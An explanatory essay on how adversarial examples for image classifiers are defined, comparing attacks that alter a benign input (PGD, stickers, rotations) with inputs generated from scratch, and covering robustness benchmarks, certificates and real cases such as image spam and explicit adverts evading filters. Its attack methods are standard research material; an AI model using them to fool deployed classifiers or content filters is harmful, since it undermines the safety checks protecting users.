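# Adversarial examples with and without a benign starting input

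## Two definitions of an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2025) describes the standard case, in which a neural network correctly recognises a photograph of a panda but labels it "wombat" after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Researchers have built similar inputs for speech recognisers, spam filters and malware detectors, but much of the theory developed around image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

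The panda picture started as an ordinary photograph, but definitions differ on whether every adversarial example must start from an existing input. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an adversarial example in a glossary as "a modified testing sample" that makes a model misbehave, which implies an original sample. The European Union's AI Act has looser wording, given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", with no mention of an original. A picture that an attacker generates from nothing therefore fits the European wording but not the NIST one. The difference matters to anyone who promises a robust model, because an attacker can generate vastly more pictures than there are slight alterations of existing ones.

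### Classifiers, true labels and distance

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one of K labels, even if x is television static. The true label o(x) is the correct answer, which for pictures usually means the answer people would give. People don't have an answer for every picture, so *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) defines o only for images that look realistic to people. These images are the valid inputs. Petersen and Zech get the same effect by adding an extra label, 0, for nonsense.

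Many valid inputs look nothing like the training data. In the panda sketch, the original photograph is both valid and typical. The noise alone is neither, since it shows no panda or wombat. The sum of the two is not strictly a photograph, but people still see a panda in it, so it has a true label and "wombat" is an error.

The error set is the set of all valid inputs on which f(x) ≠ o(x). *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), a study of classifiers on artificial data, uses the term and relates the set's size to its distance from a typical input. Ordinary test error is the probability that an input drawn from the data falls in the error set. An attacker who searches for inputs in this set has little reason to care how small that probability is.

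Researchers usually measure how close two images are by treating each one as a list of pixel values and taking a norm of the difference. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same pair of changes in opposite orders. For example, a 28-by-28 greyscale image has 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Shifting every pixel by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in l∞ and 2.8 in l2, while flipping one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both. An attack is norm-bounded if its perturbation, the change it makes to a starting input, cannot exceed a fixed size ε in the chosen norm.

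### The broad definition and the grounded one

*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, gives both definitions, one after the other. Under Definition 1, the broader one, an input is adversarial if someone "specifically crafted" it "to successfully trigger a learned model to output an incorrect answer". This definition does not require an original input, a maximum distance from that original, or a change that a human would fail to notice.

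Definition 2 defines a grounded adversarial example as one "created using a benign sample" x "and its associated label", meaning the true label of x. A benign input is one that no attacker has altered, even if its content is harmful. For a malware detector, an unaltered virus is a benign input. An adversarial example that an attacker makes without any existing benign input is ungrounded.

Definition 2 has two gaps if read strictly. It omits Definition 1's requirement that the model err, so on its own it would cover a cropped photograph that the model still classifies correctly. Presumably that requirement carries over. Definition 2 also doesn't require the new input to keep the true label of the old one. If an attacker redrew a handwritten 3 into a clear 8 and the model still classified it as a 3, the result would count as a grounded adversarial example.

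Fenaux and Kerschbaum's worked case of a grounded attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and it shows what the benign input is for. The attacker starts from a benign image x with true label y. For each pixel, the attacker works out whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's loss on y, the measure of error that training tries to make small. Every pixel then moves by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss:

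new image = Π( current image + α · sign(gradient of the loss) )

The operation Π brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its value in x back within that limit. The attacker repeats this for a set number of rounds. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's version, ε is an l∞ distance of 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, and 8 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with values between 0 and 255. The procedure uses both the image x and the label y from Definition 2. Π measures each pixel's change from x, and y is the answer the attack pushes away from. In the formal game that Fenaux and Kerschbaum later define, a grounded attacker receives exactly this pair.

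### Song and colleagues' two sets

Song and colleagues had drawn a similar-looking line six years earlier, in terms of sets. Let O be the valid images and T a collection of test images, all of them valid. With x for a test image and x′ for the candidate adversarial example, the perturbation-based set is

P = { x′ in O : some x in T has ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) ≠ f(x′) }

In words, x′ is a valid image within ε of a test image; the model gets the test image right; the two images share a true label; and the model gets x′ wrong. The unrestricted set is much shorter:

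U = { x′ in O : f(x′) ≠ o(x′) }

This is every valid image that the model gets wrong, which is to say the whole error set.

P is a subset of U because it combines U's only condition with conditions that involve x. Song and colleagues also make this point about attack methods. Their attack searches the output of a generative model, a program that produces new images of a requested class, for images that the classifier gets wrong. Replacing the generator with a lookup table that returns existing test images, and allowing a little bounded noise, would make the search close to PGD.

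The chain f(x) = o(x) = o(x′) settles an ambiguity in what counts as success. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three different tests in the literature. Some researchers compare the model's answer on x′ with its answer on x, others with the true label of x, and others with the true label of x′. Only the last test guarantees that the model is wrong about x′. All three agree if the model was right about x and if x and x′ have the same true label, which are exactly the two conditions the chain imposes. Without these conditions, the tests can disagree. For one simple family of logical rules, the paper shows that the choice of test leads to significantly different measures of robustness.

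It would be easy to take P as the formal version of "grounded". It isn't, for two reasons.

Definition 2 sets no limit on the distance between the starting input and the adversarial example. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition, and black and white stickers that cause a classifier to misread road signs. Anyone can see these changes, but both attacks are grounded because they begin with something real, a face or a sign. A plain rotation of a clean photograph is also grounded, even though rotating a detailed picture by a few degrees can change many pixel values by a lot. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) lists rotation among the attacks that fool image classifiers.

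The other difference is that Definition 2 describes how an input was made, while P and U describe the input itself. Suppose one attacker perturbs a test photograph, and another attacker's generator happens to produce an identical file. Under Definition 2, only the first attacker has a grounded adversarial example. Under Song and colleagues' definition, both files belong to P, because P requires only that a suitable test image exist nearby, whether or not anybody used it. Conversely, an attacker who adds faint noise to a private photograph that resembles nothing in T has made a grounded adversarial example that lies outside P.

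The broad definition (Definition 1) also differs from U because it depends on how an input was made. It covers only the inputs in U that somebody crafted to fool a model, whereas U also contains the model's everyday mistakes, such as a misclassified blurry snapshot that nobody tampered with. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on a defence, explicitly excludes natural errors, partly because finding them would require people to label huge collections of ordinary images.

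### "Unrestricted" and "ungrounded"

Crossing the two properties, whether an attack has a norm bound and whether it has a benign starting input, gives four combinations.

| | Grounded: starts from an existing benign input | Ungrounded: has no existing benign input |
|---|---|---|
| **Norm-bounded** | PGD; faint noise on a panda photograph | Empty |
| **Unrestricted (no norm bound)** | Rotations; eyeglass frames; stickers on a real stop sign | Images from a generative model; a stop sign that an attacker manufactures from new |

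The top right cell is empty because a norm bound limits the distance from a starting input, and an ungrounded attack has no starting input. One variant of Song and colleagues' attack generates a new picture and then adds noise of size at most ε, but this doesn't fill the cell because the bound applies only to the noise. The underlying picture can be anything the generator can produce, so the attack as a whole has no bound relative to any existing image. A generated picture that happens to land within ε of a test image doesn't fill the cell either, because although the picture belongs to P, the attacker was under no distance limit when making it.

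The two stop signs in the bottom row, which come from Song and colleagues, illustrate the difference between the columns. An attacker using stickers has to work with the sign already on the street, but one who can make a new sign can choose a different font and size, as long as people still read it as a stop sign.

So every ungrounded attack is unrestricted, but many unrestricted attacks are grounded. The literature doesn't distinguish the two terms consistently. Brown and colleagues use "unrestricted" for any attack outside a norm ball. This covers the whole bottom row, including rotations of a clean image and what they call guess-and-check, where the attacker tries likely-looking inputs until one fools the model. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), which deals with laser-scanner data, says unrestricted attacks "generate realistic new inputs from scratch",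 which describes only the right-hand cell. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) uses the word for attacks in the left-hand cell, which work by "subtly modifying the semantic content of the original images". The method in *ScoreAdv* (2025) can run with or without a reference image, so it can fall in either cell. Readers can learn little from a claim that a defence withstands unrestricted attacks unless they know whether those attacks began with real images.

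### An example on a line

The difference between the definitions is easy to compute in a toy case. Each input is a single number, and every number is a valid input. The true label is positive for numbers from 5 upward and negative below 5. The data are uniformly distributed from 0 to 10. The model classifies numbers from 5.01 upward as positive, except those from 20 to 20.1, which it wrongly classifies as negative.

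The error set has two intervals, one from 5 to 5.01 and the other from 20 to 20.1. Only the first is within the data's range. Its length is 0.01 and the range's length is 10, so the test error is 0.1%.

An attacker who can move a random data point by at most ε = 0.1 can move any point from 5.01 up to 5.11 down into the sliver. These points remain positive after the move, and the model classified them correctly before it. They span a length of 0.1, which is 1% of the data and ten times the test error. The attacker could also move 4.95 up into the sliver, but that would change the true label from negative to positive, which Song and colleagues' conditions for P rule out.

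An attacker who is free to submit any number has a much easier time. The attacker submits 20.05, every time, and always succeeds.

Suppose the developer notices the sliver and moves the model's threshold from 5.01 to 5. Test error drops to zero, and the share of starting points that an attacker can move to an error without changing their true label drops from 1% to zero. The free attacker's success rate stays at 100%, because the model still gets 20.05 wrong. The remaining errors are a hundred times ε away from the closest data point, 10, so no test point will land on them, however many the developer draws.

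Petersen and Zech treat the repaired model as one of four general cases. A classifier can agree with the truth everywhere the data fall and still err elsewhere, provided the data don't cover all the valid inputs. How many of these errors count as adversarial examples under a definition that requires a starting input depends heavily on which starting inputs it allows. Petersen and Zech's definition requires a nearby starting point but allows any input to be one, so 20 is an adversarial example to 19.95, even though 19.95 never occurs in the data. If Song and colleagues' T is drawn from the data, no starting point is close enough to 20.

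The repaired model also shows why the choice of success test matters. If success means that the model's answer changes, then 2% of the data are still vulnerable, since everything from 4.9 to 5.1 can cross the threshold with a move of 0.1. Comparing the new answer with the old true label gives the same 2%. Both tests would therefore report a 2% weakness in a region where the model makes no mistakes, because each of those moves also changes the true label and the model's answer correctly changes with it.

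The example on the line understates how close errors can be to other inputs. In high dimensions, a small error set can be close to nearly every input. Diochnos and colleagues considered uniformly random strings of n bits and an arbitrary classifier that errs on 1% of them. An attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can bring half of all strings into the error set. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 flips, and 234 flips are enough for 99% of them. (Their count includes flips that change the true label, so it isn't directly comparable with the 1% on the line.) *Adversarial Spheres* has a similar theorem for points on a sphere, which relates any model's error rate to the average distance to the nearest error. Results like these give some reason to expect that errors within the data's range will have benign inputs nearby. But they measure the error set by the probability that data fall into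 it, which is zero for the stretch from 20 to 20.1.

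## The case for requiring a benign starting input

The term "adversarial example" first referred to slightly altered copies of existing images. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), while testing the common assumption that a network which recognises a picture will also recognise near-copies of it. The assumption seemed safe because a tiny change doesn't normally turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another.

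For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that would make the network answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on l, adjusting the weight until they had a small change that worked. They found one for every network and every image they tried.

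These changes caused far more errors than random noise. One small network misclassified 1.64% of ordinary MNIST test digits. Changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training digit, while random noise of nearly twice that size caused no errors. Some altered digits also caused errors in networks other than the one they were made for. The small network misclassified 20.3% of the examples that Szegedy and colleagues made against a slightly larger network.

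*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the score moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the score moves by 3.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.14.

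The explanation suggested a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method, which amounts to PGD with a single step of size ε.

On MNIST with an ε of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. After Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on adversarial examples, the error rate fell to 17.9%.

### Copying the label

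The researchers could calculate these percentages without looking at the altered digits because they knew the true label of each original and assumed that the altered version had the same one. Goodfellow and colleagues described this as a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points", and later work calls it label propagation. The assumption is safest when the change is too small for the image format to record. An image with 8 bits per pixel discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently if every pixel differs by less than that.

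Testing a classifier on arbitrary images requires a true label for each one, and labelling by hand is slow and expensive. An attack algorithm can produce millions of images, and it produces new ones for every model. With label propagation, each image starts from a labelled original, stays close to it and keeps its label, so a computer can score the whole test.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small perturbations as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. In a published lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), Goodfellow calls this problem "the drosophila of adversarial machine learning", after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient.

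On this account, ε is limited to keep the label copied from the starting input correct. Within that limit, ε should be as large as possible so that researchers can test more of the input space. Many people assume that the perturbation has to be small so that nobody will notice it, which Goodfellow calls a misconception.

The choice of norm serves the same aim. Goodfellow compared MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In l2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, which were 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left another 4 recognisable but moved it 4.8 in l2, so an l2 limit large enough to include the noisy 4 could also include a real 9. The l∞ norm did better in this comparison, because the closest pair of different digits was 0.76 apart and the noise measured only 0.3. At the usual MNIST limit of 0.3, no image can be within range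 of two of these digits with different labels.

However, the limit, ε, can't grow much further. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square. Even with a modest ε, an image that starts near the border between two classes can end up with the wrong label.

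A known original is also useful when changes aren't limited to a norm ball. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign knows that it was a stop sign, and only has to check that it still looks like one. For malware, Goodfellow suggests changes to the code that preserve what the program does. An image generated from scratch has no original to take a label from, so somebody has to label it by looking at it or trust the generator for the label.

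Goodfellow prefers the broad definition and defends the toy game only as a choice of what to measure. A supporter of the grounded definition can go further and argue that, if a known original makes errors easy to identify, there is a good case for reserving the technical term for attacks that have one.

### The attacker's maximisation

Once every point near x has a label, an attack becomes an optimisation problem. Gilmer and colleagues write the standard version in two parts. The attacker looks for the perturbation that does the most damage:

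δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximises L(x + δ, y)

Here L is the model's loss and y is the true label of x. The tester then averages the attacker's success over starting points:

robust error = the average, over pairs (x, y) drawn from the data, of 1[ f(x + δ*) ≠ y ]

The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer differs from y and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus this average. Both formulas use y, the label of the original, even though the model's input is x + δ. If the attacker could always find the best δ, and the copied labels were right, the robust error would be the probability that a random image lies within ε of an error. Because this is an average rather than a worst case, a robust error of 30% means that an attacker who has to work from one randomly chosen image fails 70% of the time, but an attacker who can choose among many images will soon find one that works.

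Mądry and colleagues based a training method on this. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its average loss on the data. Their method finds the worst loss within ε of each data point and reduces the average of those losses, which requires repeatedly solving the attacker's problem during training. They did this using PGD with a random starting point.

One experiment on CIFAR-10 used an ε of 8 and a step size α of 2. With this ε, the attacker can change a colour value of 100 in the original image to anything from 92 to 108.

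1. The attack starts from a random point within the limits, where this value happens to be 105.
2. The gradient shows that raising the value would increase the loss, so it goes up to 107.
3. The next gradient has the same sign. The step would take the value to 109, and the projection Π brings it back to 108.
4. By now the other values have changed too, and the gradient here has turned negative. The value drops to 106.

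All 3,072 colour values in the image change this way at every step. The attack is still grounded despite the random start, because the original image sets both the limits and the label.

Repeating the step makes the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against the one-step attack at a large ε resisted that attack but had no robustness to PGD. Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained against seven-step PGD, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% against the one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

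Even twenty steps might miss the most damaging perturbation, so the researchers ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, with no outliers, and the researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This is good evidence about the networks they tested, but it doesn't prove that no worse perturbation exists within ε.

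### A shared limit

Once researchers agree on a dataset, a norm and an ε, they can compare defences directly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected the results for 186 models. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column compares each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or similar design.

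| Dataset and norm | ε | Models | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean robust accuracy | Mean accuracy lost on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ | 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ | 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, l∞ | 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model under the l∞ limit had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and an accuracy of 93.68% on unaltered images. Its developers trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% in 2017 at the same ε but with a weaker test, so the gain since then is probably a little more than the 28-point difference. On CIFAR-100, the top RobustBench model had a robust accuracy of only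 42.66%.

The shared limit also lets researchers measure small improvements. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) presents a low-compute training method that reaches 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 0.46 points above the best published method of its kind. The researchers followed an existing benchmark's protocol, with ε at 8/255, and compared their result with the published figures instead of rerunning the competing methods. To compare results this way on two sets of generated images, both groups would need to have used the same generator and the same standard for what counts as a valid image.

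### What a certificate proves

A failed attack proves little, since a better one might succeed. A certificate rules out every attack within a stated distance of the starting input, including attacks nobody has invented. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) obtains certificates by turning an existing classifier f into a new one, g. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, runs f on each, and returns the most common answer.

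Let pA be the probability that f gives the top answer on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer everywhere within an l2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

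With two classes, the proof considers the worst possible f, given only that f gives the top answer on 90% of noisy copies of x. Moving x by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noise with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f divides the space with a flat boundary at right angles to the move, so the share of top answers falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). At d = 0.5 the share is still 61%, so the top answer wins. The share reaches 50% at d = 0.64, and beyond that another answer could win, so no larger radius can be proved from pA and pB alone.

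In practice, nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network. The certifier runs f on many noisy copies and uses a cautious estimate, so the certificate holds only with high probability. Sampling also limits the radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) puts the maximum at about 4σ, and raising σ to get a larger radius makes the classifier less accurate.

Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly and certifies to a given radius. On ImageNet it was 49% at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. These radii are small for a large image. The ImageNet benchmark allows every colour value to change by 4/255, which in a 224-by-224 picture amounts to an l2 distance of about 6.1.

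The theorem holds for any input x, benign or not, including inputs that aren't pictures of anything and inputs that g misclassifies. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the misclassified case to measure an attack's strength by the radius within which a smoothed classifier provably keeps giving the same wrong answer.

A certificate for a submitted image shows that the model's answer is stable around that image, but not that the answer is correct. Suppose g certifies a submitted image x′ to a radius of 0.64. The answer for x′ must be correct if x′ was made by altering a benign image x by less than 0.64, g classifies x correctly, and x and x′ have the same true label. These conditions all depend on x, so without a benign original the argument for correctness fails, even though the certificate still holds. An attacker can therefore get a wrong answer from a certified model without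 contradicting the theorem.

### A score that is hard to compute

Robust error is hard to measure because finding the worst perturbation for a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Testers therefore use attacks that may miss the worst perturbation, and when they do, the defence looks better than it is. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work showed to be less robust than their developers had reported. Many defences looked strong because of what Goodfellow calls gradient masking, where a defence removes the gradient an attacker would use but doesn't fix the model's errors. An attacker can often still trigger those errors with examples made for another model.

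This still happens, on a smaller scale. A method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, which would make it the best model on the leaderboard. Bunzel describes it as the most robust. A stronger attack cut its score to 73.10%, below the leader's 73.71%. On CIFAR-100, the score dropped from 44.78% to 42.25%, again moving it from first place to second.

A reported robust accuracy is only an upper limit, but requiring a benign starting input makes exaggerated results easy to correct. A critic needs only an image within ε of the original that the model gets wrong, and a computer can check both conditions. Without a starting input, the defender could dispute whether the image shows what the attacker claims. Dropping the starting input also doesn't make the search easier, because the attacker then has a much larger space to cover.

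Certificates also help because, for a given model, norm and distance, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. But few defences have both figures, and RobustBench mostly covers defences tested only by attack.

### Whether the toy problem became an end in itself

Gilmer and colleagues also object to how researchers used the toy problem. They identify well over fifty papers on defences that follow the same rules, many of them presented as contributions to security. The most successful defences train directly on the quantity the benchmark measures, and the gains don't seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, had hoped that some simple method would do well on the points near known images and then also work on the points that are hard to label, but a slide in the 2018 lecture is headed "Disappointing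 outcome of toy game".

This criticism is hard to answer when it is aimed at security claims. A robust accuracy of 73.71% covers only inputs within 8/255 of images like those in the test set, and a developer who advertises it as protection against attackers in general has claimed too much. The criticism is a weaker argument against studying the toy problem, which remains unsolved. Robustness near known images may not be enough for security against the wider attack, but it is necessary, because an attacker who can submit anything can also submit a slightly altered photograph. The best CIFAR-10 model still fails on more than a quarter of test images in that easier case.

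Small perturbations are also worth studying for scientific reasons, whether or not real attackers use them. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, separate the possibility that someone will exploit the resulting errors from what those errors reveal about neural networks. In a footnote to Gilmer and colleagues' paper, Goodfellow defends research into the second question as basic research that may later be relevant to security. By 2018 this research had already produced one practical benefit, a training method derived from adversarial examples that performed best in a large comparison of ways to learn from partly labelled data.

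The benign input serves as an experimental control. The original and the altered image show the same object in the same pose and light, so the perturbation must account for any difference in the model's answer. When a model misclassifies an image generated from scratch, the cause might be the pose, the background, a flaw in the generator or something else.

With a benign starting input as a control, researchers can test explanations of adversarial examples, such as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. If that explanation were right, a network should behave as a single linear function all the way from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this by calculating exactly where a network switches from one linear function to another along the line between the two images. The two images lay in different linear regions, and the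 network switched significantly more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. These results are strong evidence against the explanation, at least in its original form, although the attack it inspired still works.

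## The case for dropping the starting input

An attacker who only wants a model to make an error may not need an original image, though a scientist who wants to explain the error needs one for comparison. Gilmer and colleagues therefore adopt a broad definition that Goodfellow helped write, under which adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a ...". In their view, the input must come from an adversary, but it doesn't have to be close to another input, strange, or hard to notice.

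The argument is that when a banned picture gets past a website's filter, the harm is the same whether the uploader changed an existing picture by 8/255 per pixel, put a thick border around it or drew a new one. If the definition of an adversarial example covers only altered pictures, researchers will test filters only on those, and attackers can use the kinds that weren't tested.

Many researchers still use a narrower definition. *Evasion Attacks* (2026), for example, defines adversarial examples as perturbed inputs that stay close to an original under a chosen constraint.

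### Who chose the original?

Gilmer and colleagues ask where the input that the attacker perturbs comes from and whether the attacker gets to choose it. In nearly all the defence papers they surveyed, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and may change it only slightly.

Few real attackers have to start from a given benign input. Earlier research on spam distinguished spammers who must deliver one particular message from those who are happy if any message gets through. The second kind can write a hundred messages and keep sending the one that works.

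Sometimes an original input exists but doesn't affect the outcome. For example, a camera at the door records a person's disguise, not the face underneath. How much the disguise changes the person's face would matter only if the defender had seen that face first.

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers' options into five action spaces and looked for real systems that fit each. They found none for the most restrictive, in which people must be unable to tell the altered input from the original. Attackers often prefer subtle changes because they can then deny the attack more easily or keep using it for longer. But if no invisible change works, they can make a visible one or pick a different original.

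Critics of small perturbations searched for such a system in 2018 and found none. One could have existed then or appeared since, but the papers they criticised had strong reason to give an example. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) also found it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems.

The search by Gilmer and colleagues counts against assuming small perturbations much more than it counts against assuming a starting input. They easily found attackers who begin with an existing item. For example, pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get the video past a system that detects copies, so they crop it, add a large background or film a television screen. Viewers tolerate these conspicuous changes because they want to see that particular match, which is also why the pirates have to start with footage of it.

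### Cheaper ways to cause an error

Papers on small perturbations often use the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues reply that such an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and defeats every model. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

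They make similar replies to other examples. A driver might alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but people can review the photographs, and anyone wrongly fined can challenge the fine in court. Fake mud would hide the plate from the reviewers too. A fraudster might alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but the bank will reverse the payment once a teller looks at the image. An old-fashioned forgery could fool the teller as well.

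These replies also count against the broad definition. A sign lying on the ground is not an adversarial example under either definition, because the model hasn't mislabelled anything. Gilmer and colleagues accept that when an attacker has an easier route that needs no labelling error, the whole game between attacker and classifier may leave out something important about security.

The cost argument also applies to the newly manufactured stop sign that Song and colleagues describe. Making and installing a sign takes more work than adding stickers to the old one, and pushing the old one over takes even less. But people still see a normal stop sign and have no reason to report it, so an attacker who wants the effect to last might accept the extra work. Song and colleagues conclude that any input which fools the classifier without confusing people is a potential threat. Their example shows a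 gap in defences that consider only altered signs, though not that anyone has exploited it.

The easiest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe is the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every model with a test error above zero is vulnerable. If the inputs are drawn independently from the data, the average number of tries is one divided by the test error.

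Some defences make this attack easier because they lower accuracy on unaltered images. Given the average accuracies Bunzel collected for CIFAR-10 under the l∞ limit, the attacker needs about eight tries against a defended model and about twenty against an ordinary one.

Robust accuracy counts these failures, since a perturbation of zero is within any ε, but it doesn't account for the attacker's second try. The comparison is also a little unfair to the defended models. An attacker who can compute good perturbations will fool an ordinary model far more often than once in twenty tries, so the defended model is the worse choice only when attackers lack the skill or access to compute them.

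Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog, have tried something close to the test set attack. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for the tag #NotHotDog and collected cases where users had fooled the app. Their examples include a granola bar and a traffic cone, which are plain test set attacks, and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, which took some staging. The users presumably had no special expertise, and they didn't know the app's training data or design.

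Nothing was at stake here, and people tend to post their successes, so we can't tell from the tweets how many tries an error took. Gilmer and colleagues measured this for a different crude attack, which draws a line at a random angle across an MNIST digit. It took a median of six queries to cause an error in the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small perturbations. The attack starts from a real digit, but it needs no gradients or access to the model's parameters.

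### Two attacks on speech recognition

Researchers have attacked speech recognition both with and without a recording that has to stay recognisable, which allows a direct comparison. Gilmer and colleagues describe hidden voice commands, sounds that people hear as meaningless noise but a device recognises as instructions. In follow-up work, researchers instead made small changes to clean recordings. The altered audio was 99% similar to the original, but speech-to-text systems transcribed it incorrectly.

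The clean recording supplies a true label because its words are known, a listener can still hear them, and a tester can compare them with the model's transcript. The noise has no reference transcript, so to call the device's response an error, the tester has to treat "no command" as the correct answer, much as Petersen and Zech add a label for nonsense. Without such a label, the noise falls outside Song and colleagues' set U, which contains only valid inputs, even though a broad definition ought to cover this kind of attack.

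Which attack is more dangerous depends on whether anyone is there to hear it. Suppose an attacker hides a command in a voicemail or television advert to make a home assistant unlock a door. If the owner is in the room, a normal-sounding recording may arouse less suspicion than a burst of noise, although a short noise might go unnoticed in a busy household. If the assistant confirms commands aloud, its reply reveals either attack. If nobody is home, the attacker doesn't need to disguise the command.

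The owner never hears the clean original, so staying close to it helps an attacker only by making the audio sound innocent. An attacker could also compose an innocent-sounding recording from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the more general question is which sounds people would not find suspicious, and nobody has a formula for determining this.

### What real attackers do

There is less evidence about real attackers than the number of reported attacks suggests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from the public collection MITRE ATLAS. One of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, sometimes against production systems. Those cases show that an attack is possible, but it is often unclear who else would want to carry it out.

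Image spam is the clearest case of real attackers working without a starting input. Spammers attach a picture containing an advertisement to an email and design the picture to get past filters. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example and describe the entire image as crafted from scratch. The spammer needs the advertisement to be readable, but doesn't need the picture to resemble any earlier one.

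Explicit adverts on social media are a more mixed case. Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Stealthy Porn*, collected 4,042,698 images from 76,752 popular posts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, two Chinese platforms that ban explicit pictures. Their search tool worked in steps:

1. It kept images that contained text or a QR code, because an advert has to tell people how to respond.
2. It located the people in each image and checked each region separately for explicit content. Advertisers can distort much of a picture, but they have to leave some of it recognisable.
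3. It ran four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept the images that at least one of them missed.

The tool found 4,353 such adverts, and all four detectors missed 35.6% of them. That percentage overstates how often explicit adverts get through, because the tool had already discarded any that every detector caught.

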